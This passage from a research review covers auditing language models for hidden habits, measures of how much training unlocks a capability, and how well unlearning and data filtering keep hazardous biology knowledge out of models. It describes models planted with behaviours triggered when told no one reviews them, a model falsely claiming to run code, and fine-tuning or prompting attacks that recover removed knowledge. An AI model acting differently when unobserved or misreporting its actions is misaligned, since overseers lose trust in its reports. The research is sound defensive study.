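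The experimenters first gave each of five copies of Qwen3-8B a bad habit, such as failing to mention an obvious danger. The habit appeared only when the model's instructions said that nobody would review its replies. Five control models learned from the same kinds of request but always behaved well. Ten prompting tricks failed to distinguish the two groups. The experimenters then trained every model on 450 examples of the bad behaviour, without the instruction that triggered it, and updated 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden habit learned the behaviour more strongly than its control.

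The difference between the two models in a pair depended on the size of the fraction. With too few parameters, neither model learned anything, and with too many, both learned the behaviour. Most pairs differed most when the fraction was 3% to 10%. Similarly, the two models in the first section's invented table differed clearly only at the middle budget.

Kane and colleagues then removed the controls and trained each of the five models on all five behaviours. Four learned their own hidden behaviour almost as well with 5% of the parameters as with all of them, and learned the other behaviours much less well. The fifth model, whose hidden behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished, struggled to learn even that behaviour, so an auditor using this test would have missed it.

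The method also worked on seven models from AuditBench, a collection that other researchers had built. It distinguished each model from the ordinary version using 200 examples that were related to the hidden behaviour but didn't match it exactly. An auditor may therefore not need to guess the behaviour precisely, although Kane and colleagues don't know how close the guess must be.

Two further tests used behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. Training 5% of its parameters on examples of this produced 64% of the effect of training them all. An extensive search had never found the model lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs, and training 5% of the parameters on those behaviours produced none of the effect. Google's Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress in long conversations. Matching full training took 15% to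 25% of the parameters when the experimenters compared Gemma with other models, but 5% was enough when they compared distress with unrelated behaviours such as replying in Greek. Because the fraction changed with the comparison, it is evidently not a stable measure on its own of how deeply hidden a behaviour is.

These experiments concern the models' tendencies rather than their skills. Any of the models could leave out a warning if asked, so the results don't establish that the method can find a hidden skill, such as writing working attack code. Kane and colleagues also haven't worked out how often the method would raise a false alarm or miss a real case.

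### What EDL depends on

EDL depends on the training method as well as the model, and their effects can be hard to separate. Donoway and colleagues describe two trainers who use the same data and starting model, but one changes the weights a tenth as much at each step. That trainer's losses fall more slowly and add up to a larger total, even if both trainers eventually reach the same test loss. Model B in the worked example could be model A trained with a poorly chosen setting. The 39 bits would then reflect that choice, and B might have had the skill from the start.

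How the examples are grouped also changes the EDL. Most training handles examples in batches and updates the weights once per batch, so every example in a batch counts at its loss before the update. If A took its four examples as one batch, and each had an initial loss of 2.0 bits, the losses would add up to 8.0 bits instead of 2.6. Assuming the same final test loss, the EDL would be 7.6 bits instead of 2.2. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same method throughout any comparison, which makes comparisons between models fair but doesn't show how few bits a better method would need.

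The measure can also be negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is at least zero on average, provided that each training step, on average, leaves the model no worse on new examples. This condition can fail if the steps are too large or if training continues until the model memorises its examples. Suppose that A's trainer repeated the four examples so often that the test loss climbed back to 0.8. The EDL would then be 2.6 − 3.2 = −0.6 bits. Greenblatt and colleagues got their best results by repeating a few demonstrations many times, so this is a realistic risk in the experiments where EDL would be useful.

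If a model gets more answers right but becomes badly overconfident about the rest, its test loss can rise while its accuracy improves. A negative EDL therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less capable. Someone worried about misuse would care about the accuracy, so testers comparing EDL with a threshold for a dangerous task would also have to record how often the model completed it.

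Small datasets make the estimate noisy. The relative uncertainty in EDL per example shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so it is about ten times larger with 4 examples than with 400. Elicitation is supposed to happen within the first few examples, where the measurement is least reliable. Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting a margin of error and repeating the calculation with different data. Large datasets need an accurate test loss because the formula multiplies it by the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, an error of 0.01 bits in the test loss shifts the EDL by 100 bits.

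EDL doesn't count the questions or the training method, because Bob has both before Alice sends anything. An attacker would need both, and in practice choosing the questions may take as much expertise as answering them. The framework also covers only training on supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, Alice has no answer to encode, and Donoway and colleagues leave that case to future work.

*Bits That Count* lists no dangerous capabilities among its task types. The closest is answering science questions, which is very different from planning a laboratory procedure or breaking into a computer network. *Bits That Count* suggests that its measurements could help people design safety tests by showing which skills are easy to unlock.

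## The shortest program that adapts a model to a task

EDL applies only when the trainer supplies worked answers, so it can't compare such training with a well-chosen prompt or a small file of changed weights, which can also raise a model's score. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts all three on one scale. Its measure, *task complexity*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task. If the program can use a model's weights without counting them toward its length, the length measures how much information someone has to add to the model to reach that score.

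### The dispute about what later training adds

Vergara-Browne and colleagues wanted to settle an argument about *post-training*, the training a model gets after pre-training, such as fine-tuning on sample conversations. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, and human judges rated its replies equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

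Style strongly affects how people judge conversation, and critics doubted that the result would hold for harder skills. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of such problems, the LIMA copy scored 14.7% and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But GPT-4o, comparing their replies to the same problems, chose the LIMA copy's 84% of the time. Formatting mistakes had mostly stopped after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew into the thousands.

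Raghavendra and colleagues also showed that post-training can add facts. They fine-tuned a model on direct questions about 100 news events that happened after its training data ended. Its accuracy rose from 8% to 65% on those questions and from 12% to 37% on questions that needed one more step of reasoning.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* that post-training mostly amplifies behaviour already latent in the model, but that its effects are far from superficial. He adds that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new to a model.

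The trouble was partly that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Critics took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible score, but supporters could reply that a few examples bring it most of the way.

### Defining task complexity

A task T, in this framework, consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each one, and a rule for scoring the outputs. For GSM8K the inputs are word problems, and a correct answer scores 1. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. If δ (delta) is the target score, then

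C(T_δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T.

A program that solved 90% of school word problems with no model to call on would presumably be very long, because it would have to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a solution. A program that can use a model's weights, written θ (theta), may be much shorter:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

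The weights don't count towards the program's length. Access to them can't make the shortest program longer, because the program doesn't have to use them. The difference between the shortest length without the weights and with them, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if

C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b.

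This means that some program of at most b bits brings the model to a score of δ. Here b and δ are the budget and threshold of a learning curve, with the budget counted in bits. But a learning curve describes one training method, whereas C(T_δ | θ) is the minimum program length over all possible methods.

The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large but a pre-trained model is (b, δ)-adaptable with a small b and a high δ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to decide what counts as small or high, so they plot the whole trade-off between program length and score. This removes some of the disagreement, because the same model might need only a very short program to reach 70% but an extremely long one to reach 90%. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a supporter can always choose a larger b.

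### Three ways to build a short program

The experimenters wrote their programs in Python and counted the length of their own script and the data or weights that came with it, but not Python's published libraries. The scripts took up about 2,000 to 8,400 bits. In the longer programs, most of the length came from the data or weights.

One kind of program contains compressed training examples. It decompresses and trains the model on one batch at a time, then answers the test questions with the trained model. The model itself compresses the examples, so their compressed length is Alice's total in the EDL exchange, with nothing subtracted. By definition, the program must also be self-contained, so it can't assume that the questions are already available. The experimenters tried subsets of 8 to 32,768 examples and the full datasets.

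Another kind of program contains a few changed parameters. The experimenters train a LoRA adapter in advance, store it in the program and count 16 bits for each added weight. They also use a variant, Bayesian-LoRA, which learns how many weights to keep and how precisely to store them. The examples used to train the adapter don't add to the program's length, because the finished program doesn't contain them.

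A program can also leave the model's weights unchanged and give the model only a compressed prompt, with a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. Its length is the length of the script plus the number of bits the model uses to encode the prompt.

The changes made by fine-tuning can take more bits to store than the compressed training data. The largest training set, 395,000 mathematics examples, compressed to about 30 million bits. According to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), LoRA at its smallest ordinary setting trains about 3 million parameters in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. At 16 bits each, those parameters take 48 million bits. Another research group had compressed the changes made by fine-tuning to about one bit per model parameter and concluded that fine-tuning adds little information. For a model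 with three billion parameters, that is still 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the compressed dataset.

### How short the programs were

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, which all have published weights and training data. For the main results, they used the version of each model from the end of its first stage of pre-training. The tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows simple rules such as writing only in lowercase. They scored translation with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

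| Task | Model | Score before | Score after | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Olmo3 32B | Under 30% | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Mathematics | Olmo3 32B | Under 30% | 78.4% | About 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| Translation | Olmo3 7B | 22.6 BLEU | 34.4 BLEU | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |
| Instruction following | All three | Not adapted | Best score reached | Just over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) |

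The 151-kilobyte program is about the size of one photograph from ImageNet, a standard image dataset. By comparison, SmolLM3's first stage of pre-training used about 32 terabytes of text. The shortest useful programs contained prompts, medium-length ones contained training examples, and the longest contained parameters.

The 545-byte program is strong evidence that Olmo3 32B could already do most of the mathematics. The script must take up roughly half of those bytes or more, which leaves room for only a few sentences. The unadapted model would have scored below 30% on an ordinary test.

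A program of 151 kilobytes is weaker evidence that the model already had the ability. It could hold about 25,000 words of plain text, or much more if a language model compressed the text, which is enough for a substantial manual. A program that is tiny compared with the pre-training data may therefore still be long enough to teach a model something new, so its length alone doesn't show whether it taught the model an ability or elicited one.

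The critics were also partly right about the highest scores. Even the largest programs, thousands of times longer, improved little on 78.4%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that reaching the best possible score may take considerably more information.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues disagree more sharply with *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which counts knowledge as superficial only if training the model's output layer is enough to bring it out. By that test, reasoning tasks need more than superficial knowledge. But when Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo3 7B, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than their own. The earlier result may therefore reflect that way of adapting a model more than how much the model had left to learn.

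### How post-training changed the length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared SmolLM3 3B and Olmo3 7B at different stages of training. When Olmo3 7B had random weights, no program got it to score above 1.1% on mathematics. After pre-training, the best score was 67.6%, which required a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). The best score on instruction following required about 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes). SmolLM3's score on mathematics levelled off at 58.4% only with a program of about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes).

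After post-training, programs shorter than a kilobyte were enough for strong performance, and lengthening them beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved the scores. The best scores also rose, with SmolLM3's going from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction following. For Olmo3 7B, the program length needed for a strong score fell by a factor of at least 500 on mathematics and at least 2,500 on instruction following.

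The fall from gigabytes is probably exaggerated. The SmolLM3 model takes up 6.2 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so the 6.2-gigabyte program evidently contained a complete fine-tuned copy of the weights. The experimenters made those weights by training on a dataset that compresses to about 30 million bits, so a program that contained the dataset and repeated the training should reach roughly the same score with less than 4 megabytes. The Olmo3 figures are a better guide to the size of the effect.

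A developer's ordinary post-training can therefore greatly shorten the program needed to adapt a model to a task. An evaluator who measured that length on the pre-trained model would have to measure it again on the release version. In these experiments, the program became so short that the model had little left to learn. A program of a few hundred bytes may be little more than the script that runs the model, in which case the model can already do the task and a standard test would show it.

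It is less clear whether post-training also makes tasks easier to learn when the developer didn't train on them. The post-training data for both models included material for GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say could explain part of the fall. To separate the two effects, they plotted curves for translation and for a task about explaining whether one sentence follows from another, but they draw no conclusion from these curves. The developers also trained their models in a stage between pre-training and post-training. If the pre-trained versions in this comparison came from before that stage, as in the main experiments, the extra training may explain some of the fall.

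The news-event experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues gives a little evidence on unfamiliar material. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on multi-step questions that contained no recent facts before teaching it the new events. That copy ended at 55% on the harder questions, compared with 37% for a copy without this earlier training. Before learning the new events, the two copies had scored 27% and 12%, so they gained nearly the same amount from the new facts. If the threshold were 50%, though, only the copy with the earlier training would have crossed it.

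Post-training can also make learning harder. Raghavendra and colleagues wanted to use the standard chat version of Llama-3 8B in the same experiment, but its developer had trained it to refuse questions about events after its training data ended. When they tried to fine-tune the refusals away, the model's behaviour got worse, so they dropped the model. An evaluator can't assume that the released version is the easier one to train.

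### Why measured costs are upper bounds

Nobody can calculate C(T_δ | θ) exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the same obstacle for *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. Task complexity extends that idea to tasks with many inputs and imperfect scores.

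A program that works gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, and the true minimum could be far lower. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining a few training examples with a few adjustable parameters. This didn't help, and they couldn't tell whether their programs were already close to the shortest or the idea was poor.

Morris and colleagues show how far a better method can lower a bound. They replaced the millions of parameters in ordinary LoRA with fixed random changes to the weights, and trained only 13 numbers that control how strongly each change applies. These numbers take up 26 bytes, not counting the code. Training them with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while training them on worked answers raised it to only 83%.

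Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and the developer had already post-trained this model. They suspect that the Qwen models also saw similar problems in pre-training. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters. In its experiments on harder problems, the same paper lists the Qwen model's GSM8K score before this training as 88%, so much of the 15-point gain may have come from the prompt or the answer format. On one set of competition problems, however, training 13 numbers raised the score from 30% to 54.5%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly learned to write out longer solutions.

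Program length also doesn't measure the work of finding the program. To find the 13 numbers for GSM8K, Morris and colleagues made three passes through 7,500 problems, with the model attempting each problem four times per pass. That makes 90,000 graded attempts in a single training run, and they tried seven learning rates with three runs each. The 26 bytes don't include this computing, the problems, the grader or the expertise. A program that contains training examples also takes computing to run, because it must train the model before it can answer anything.

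A program's length can make developing it look much easier than it is. Length is a better measure of the effort required of someone who only has to download the program. Once one skilled group has found a 151-kilobyte program for an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware to run the model can copy the program.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their framework to judge whether releasing a model's weights is safe. If the weights contain little information about an unsafe task, so that C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is small, then releasing them doesn't make the task much easier. But they have no good way to estimate C(T_δ), which would require finding the shortest program that does the task without any model. An upper bound on C(T_δ | θ) also wouldn't be enough to show that the difference is small, because a shorter program might exist, which would make the difference larger. Testers could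 still show that a release adds little by finding a short program that does the task without the model.

The experiments used only harmless tasks, with plentiful training examples and answers that a computer can check. Someone adapting a model to a hazardous task may have few good examples and no safe way to test whether an answer works. They could therefore fail to find a program that adapts the model, even if a very short one exists.

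## Models from which hazardous knowledge was withheld or removed

Researchers who try to keep hazardous knowledge out of AI models often measure how much training a model needs to learn it, because they need to know whether the knowledge stays out. They have two main approaches. *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model without damaging the rest. *Data filtering* removes text about a subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. After either one, the model should do badly on questions about the subject, but a low score is weak evidence of safety if a little more training would raise it.

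*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared models that had unlearned medicine with models trained on filtered data. The unlearned models were initially much worse at predicting medical text, so an ordinary test would have ranked them lowest in medical knowledge. Yet they needed the least training to catch up with a model from which no medical knowledge had been withheld or removed.

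### The WMDP test

Much of this work uses WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). The questions cover weapons-related knowledge that is harmless in itself. A high score shows that a model can pick out the right facts, but not that it can help someone carry out laboratory work.

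Models can also score above chance without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest of the four answers gives 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model that picked up this habit during fine-tuning would seem to have relearned some biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a 1,076-question version in which the model never sees the options together, so it can't compare them.

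Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which later researchers often use for comparison. RMU trains the model so that its internal activity moves towards a random pattern when it reads hazardous text and stays as it was when it reads other text.

### Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

If an unlearned model answers correctly after a tester fine-tunes it on the facts it was supposed to lose, the fine-tuning may have uncovered those facts or taught them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguished these possibilities by fine-tuning on some of the facts and testing on others.

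Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has really removed the answer, then the finished weights would look no different, apart from chance variation, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols, with Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning process,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

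where I is *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

One study used sets of facts in which knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest, such as the years of various twentieth-century events. The researchers applied unlearning to all the facts, fine-tuned the model on 628 of them as multiple-choice questions, and tested it on 157 others. Fine-tuning on the 628 can't teach the model the other answers, so if its accuracy on the 157 rises, those answers must still have been in the weights.

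One dataset made it possible to check this reasoning. It paired randomly generated names with randomly generated birthdays, so no model could have seen the data before. After training on most of the birthdays, a model that had never learned the others scored at most 31.2% on them, not far above guessing. Most experiments on password-locked models lack such a control.

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tested three unlearning methods. One was RMU. Another, *gradient difference*, trains the model to find the unwanted text less likely while it continues to practise on other text. The last trains the model on wrong answers. They then calculated

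recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining).

For facts the model had learned in pre-training, including a set of WMDP questions, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. These figures are for unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. In one test with RMU, Deeb and Roger strengthened the unlearning until accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered much of the unlearned knowledge.

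The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%. Guessing alone would score about 25%, so the model would have regained 81% of the original's lead over chance. Even with this correction, most of the knowledge had only been hidden, not removed.

The results for birthdays were different when Deeb and Roger first taught them to a model by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods, which is close to what guessing would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Researchers who test unlearning on facts they have just taught a model by fine-tuning may therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pre-training.

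The attack could also miss hidden knowledge. If a model hid each fact in a different place, uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case by training a model to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%, so the attack worked in this case. The attack can't be used on a skill such as programming, though, because nobody can divide programming into unrelated parts.

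The most important result for misuse is that the attackers could get facts they didn't have from the model by training it on other facts of the same kind. Deeb and Roger point out that no particular number of fine-tuning steps separates hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. A method might leave all the information in place and only make fine-tuning slow.

### Withholding the knowledge from the start

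O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on a larger scale than earlier public work. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered the data for some of them. The filter searched for terms associated with hazardous biology. In the strict version, they discarded every document it flagged, 8.42% of those in the main part of pre-training. In a milder version, they used a small language model to review the flagged documents in the final part of pre-training and restored those it classified as harmless.

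Filtering worked well on the ordinary tests. When the filtered models couldn't see the answer options together, they did no better than chance on the biology questions, and they showed no clear loss on unrelated subjects. (Less filtering may have less effect: OpenAI reduced the biology data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, but its biology performance stayed on trend, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).)

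O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on biology text related to the test, for up to 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). Each run took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning substantially throughout, more than ten times as much as unfiltered models with protections added after pre-training.

Those protections were circuit breaking, alone or combined with training against simulated attacks on the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking here, although it had mostly failed to do so in Le and colleagues' experiments. The models and training differed, so the earlier result evidently doesn't hold for every use of circuit breaking.

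Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking. Articles on general subjects could have taught the model very little hazardous biology, so it must have had the knowledge already. Fine-tuning on the same articles had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores, which is good evidence that those models lacked the knowledge. An attacker or an auditor could run this test without any hazardous text.

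The attack by O'Brien and colleagues lasted 10,000 steps, a figure they use to compare learning curves. It doesn't mark the point at which a model crossed a threshold for danger. They say that other attacks would probably work better than theirs.

Filtering training data seems to work less well against bad behaviour than against knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaving. They suggest that a model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to answer questions about virology, but needs hardly any special knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. If so, a model may need little training to learn such behaviour, however carefully a developer filters the data.

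### When the user supplies the missing facts

A model that hasn't learned a fact can still use it if the fact is in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked the questions once without the abstracts and once with them. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts.

| Attack | Model trained on filtered data | Model protected by circuit breaking |
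|---|---|---|
| Long fine-tuning on biology text | Substantial resistance | Protection fails early |
| Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles | No change | Protection fails quickly |
| Putting the relevant abstract in the prompt | Answers well | Mostly fails to answer |
| Fine-tuning, with the abstract in the prompt | Answers well | Answers well |

An attacker therefore needs much more effort to give the same filtered model the missing knowledge by changing its weights than by putting the right page in its prompt. Filtering removed the model's knowledge of biology but not its ability to understand text about it. Fine-tuning has to store many facts in the weights so that the model can recall any of them later, while a prompt has to contain only the facts needed for the current question. Circuit breaking has the opposite weakness because it leaves the facts in the model and mainly disrupts the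 model's use of them.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped against each attack on its own. The combined model had no stored knowledge to uncover and had trouble using the abstract. But no defence worked against fine-tuning and the abstract together, probably because fine-tuning restored the model's ability to use biology text and the abstract then supplied the facts.

The prompting route took few resources, but it was tested on a very easy task. O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially after reading the abstract, so the test measured reading comprehension more than expertise. Answering all 1,000 questions would also require about 1,000 abstracts. A model with a search tool could find them, but O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person could too. The model may then add little. The experiment doesn't show whether a filtered model could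 combine facts from many papers to solve a problem that none of them answers.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Filters make mistakes, and a few hazardous paragraphs may appear in an otherwise harmless document. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project of Anthropic and its fellows programme, tests a method that tolerates some of these mistakes. The researchers train the model on all the data but confine its knowledge of the unwanted subject to a small set of parameters, which they then delete.

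Before training, a method called *selective gradient masking* reserves some of the network's parameters for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject can change only those parameters. The method switches them off for some of the remaining text, so that the model learns to work without them, and trains on the rest normally. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text about the subject also tends to change them more than the other parameters.

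In a small experiment with stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues tested how much this helps with labelling errors. They tried to remove Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens.

The idea came from *Gradient Routing* (2024), which had already tested retraining. It deleted the part of a model associated with virology, then retrained the model on virology text. The model's loss was still 0.182 higher on WMDP's biology text, compared with 0.032 higher on general web pages.

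For their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model. Their threshold and method are both explicit, so the results are learning costs in the full sense:

- The model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed 50 steps and 13 million biology tokens.
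- A model trained without the biology articles needed 325 steps and 85 million tokens.
- A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens.
- The model with deleted parameters also needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens.

Biology made up 3.7% of a training set of 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million tokens. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the strictly filtered model therefore needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model had seen. The RMU model needed less than a tenth as much. This is roughly what one would expect if the filtered model had to learn the subject and the RMU model mostly had to recover it.

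Selective gradient masking only matched strict filtering in how much fine-tuning the model needed to relearn the removed knowledge, but the model kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as medicine. It was also slightly worse overall, as if about 5% of the computing had been wasted, which could have made it slower to relearn. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that was equally weak in general, the two learning curves converged in the later part of fine-tuning. The models were also too small to produce meaningful WMDP scores, and they expect models trained with gradient masking to have the same weakness as filtered models when the user supplies the facts.

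In October 2026, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* described a similar method for models that have already been through pre-training. It applies to *mixture-of-experts* models, in which different inputs pass through different groups of parameters, called experts. The method moves hazardous knowledge into added experts and then deletes them. After the deletion, the rest of the model still accounted for 30.5 to 36.6 points of the WMDP biology score, which a separate clean-up step then removed. As with unlearning, a low score after the clean-up doesn't show how much of the knowledge left after the deletion is gone and how much is hidden.

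### Filtering individual words

Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one version, called *loss masking*, they left the medical tokens in the input but didn't train the model to predict them. In another, they replaced them with a blank marker.

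They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it caught up with an unfiltered model. The table shows their results for the largest models alongside those of Shilov and colleagues. It lists the number of tokens each model needed as a multiple of the number the RMU model needed.

| Method | Shilov and colleagues, biology, 254 million parameters | Rathi and Radford, medicine, 1.8 billion parameters |
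|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering whole documents | 6.5 to 7 | 1.5 |
| Deleting reserved parameters | 7 | Not tested |
| Loss masking of tokens | Not tested | 3 |
| Replacing tokens | Not tested | 13 |

Document filtering was much harder to undo than RMU in one experiment but only slightly harder in the other. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference. Rathi and Radford found that RMU lost its robustness faster than filtering as models grew, so the gap should have been wider in the larger model. The medical filter may have missed more relevant text, since web pages on many subjects mention illness and treatment. The two groups may also have applied RMU at different strengths. A claim that a defence is "ten times more robust than unlearning" therefore means little without details of how the unlearning was done.

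Rathi and Radford's best-known figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, measures the model's capability after training, not how much training it needs to relearn what was removed. Their largest model with replaced tokens predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. Replacing tokens was therefore more than 200 times as effective as filtering documents by this measure, but about nine times as effective when measured by the training needed to undo it.

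With both filtering and unlearning, larger models also needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a proportion of the computing used in pre-training. The computing a small model needs for relearning therefore can't simply be multiplied by the difference in size to predict how much a large model would need.

### Making later training less effective

Some researchers try directly to make hazardous knowledge harder for a model to learn. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) addresses the problem that developers can't see the data an attacker will use after release. The method first trains a trial copy of the model on other text about the forbidden subject and records which internal switches become more active. It then pushes those switches so far towards "off" in the real model that small changes to their inputs have almost no effect. Training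 uses such effects to determine how to adjust a model, so there is very little signal for turning the switches back on.

RepNoise, an earlier method, had a similar purpose. Deeb and Roger tested it on a model that RepNoise's creators supplied. After trying a wide range of training settings, they got that model to the same accuracy they could reach by fine-tuning the original model. Gradient sealing uses a different mechanism and may hold up better, but it needs the same kind of test.

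### Genome models

Evo 2 is an open-weight biological model trained to predict DNA sequences, much as a language model predicts text. Its developers deliberately left viruses that can infect human cells out of its training data. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this made the model worse at predicting the sequences of human viruses and at related tasks.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this performance fine-tuning could restore. Evo 2's predictions for viruses closely related to those in the fine-tuning data quickly became about as good as its predictions for harmless DNA from its original training. Its predictions for more distant relatives improved less. In one case, a standard measure of prediction error fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless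 DNA. In another, the predictions did not improve significantly even after much longer training.

Researchers also tested whether Evo 2 could predict the effects of mutations that had already been measured in the laboratory. They scored its ranking of the mutations by correlation, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still weak but much closer to the score of a comparable model whose developers hadn't filtered its data. Even before fine-tuning, a simple statistical model could extract some of the relevant information from Evo 2's internal activity.

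Related viruses resemble one another, so training on some of them teaches a model about the others. Evo 2's quick recovery on close relatives therefore doesn't prove that it already had the missing knowledge. Deeb and Roger could exclude this explanation because the facts they used were unrelated to one another. Whether the model already had the knowledge or learned it from related viruses hardly matters to an attacker, and a developer who leaves out only a few species has reason to worry in either case.

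A modified Evo 2 that catches up with an unfiltered model may still not be dangerous, because the unfiltered model might itself be of little use for causing harm. Shilov and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, set their thresholds in the same way. This avoids having to decide how much knowledge is dangerous, but it can't show whether the defence keeps a model below a dangerous level.

A second group tested the same safeguard in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, concludes from both studies in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that leaving out data slows or deters people who want to misuse such models but doesn't stop them. The results on distant relatives suggest that the delay could vary a great deal with the target.

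### How the cost depends on the attacker

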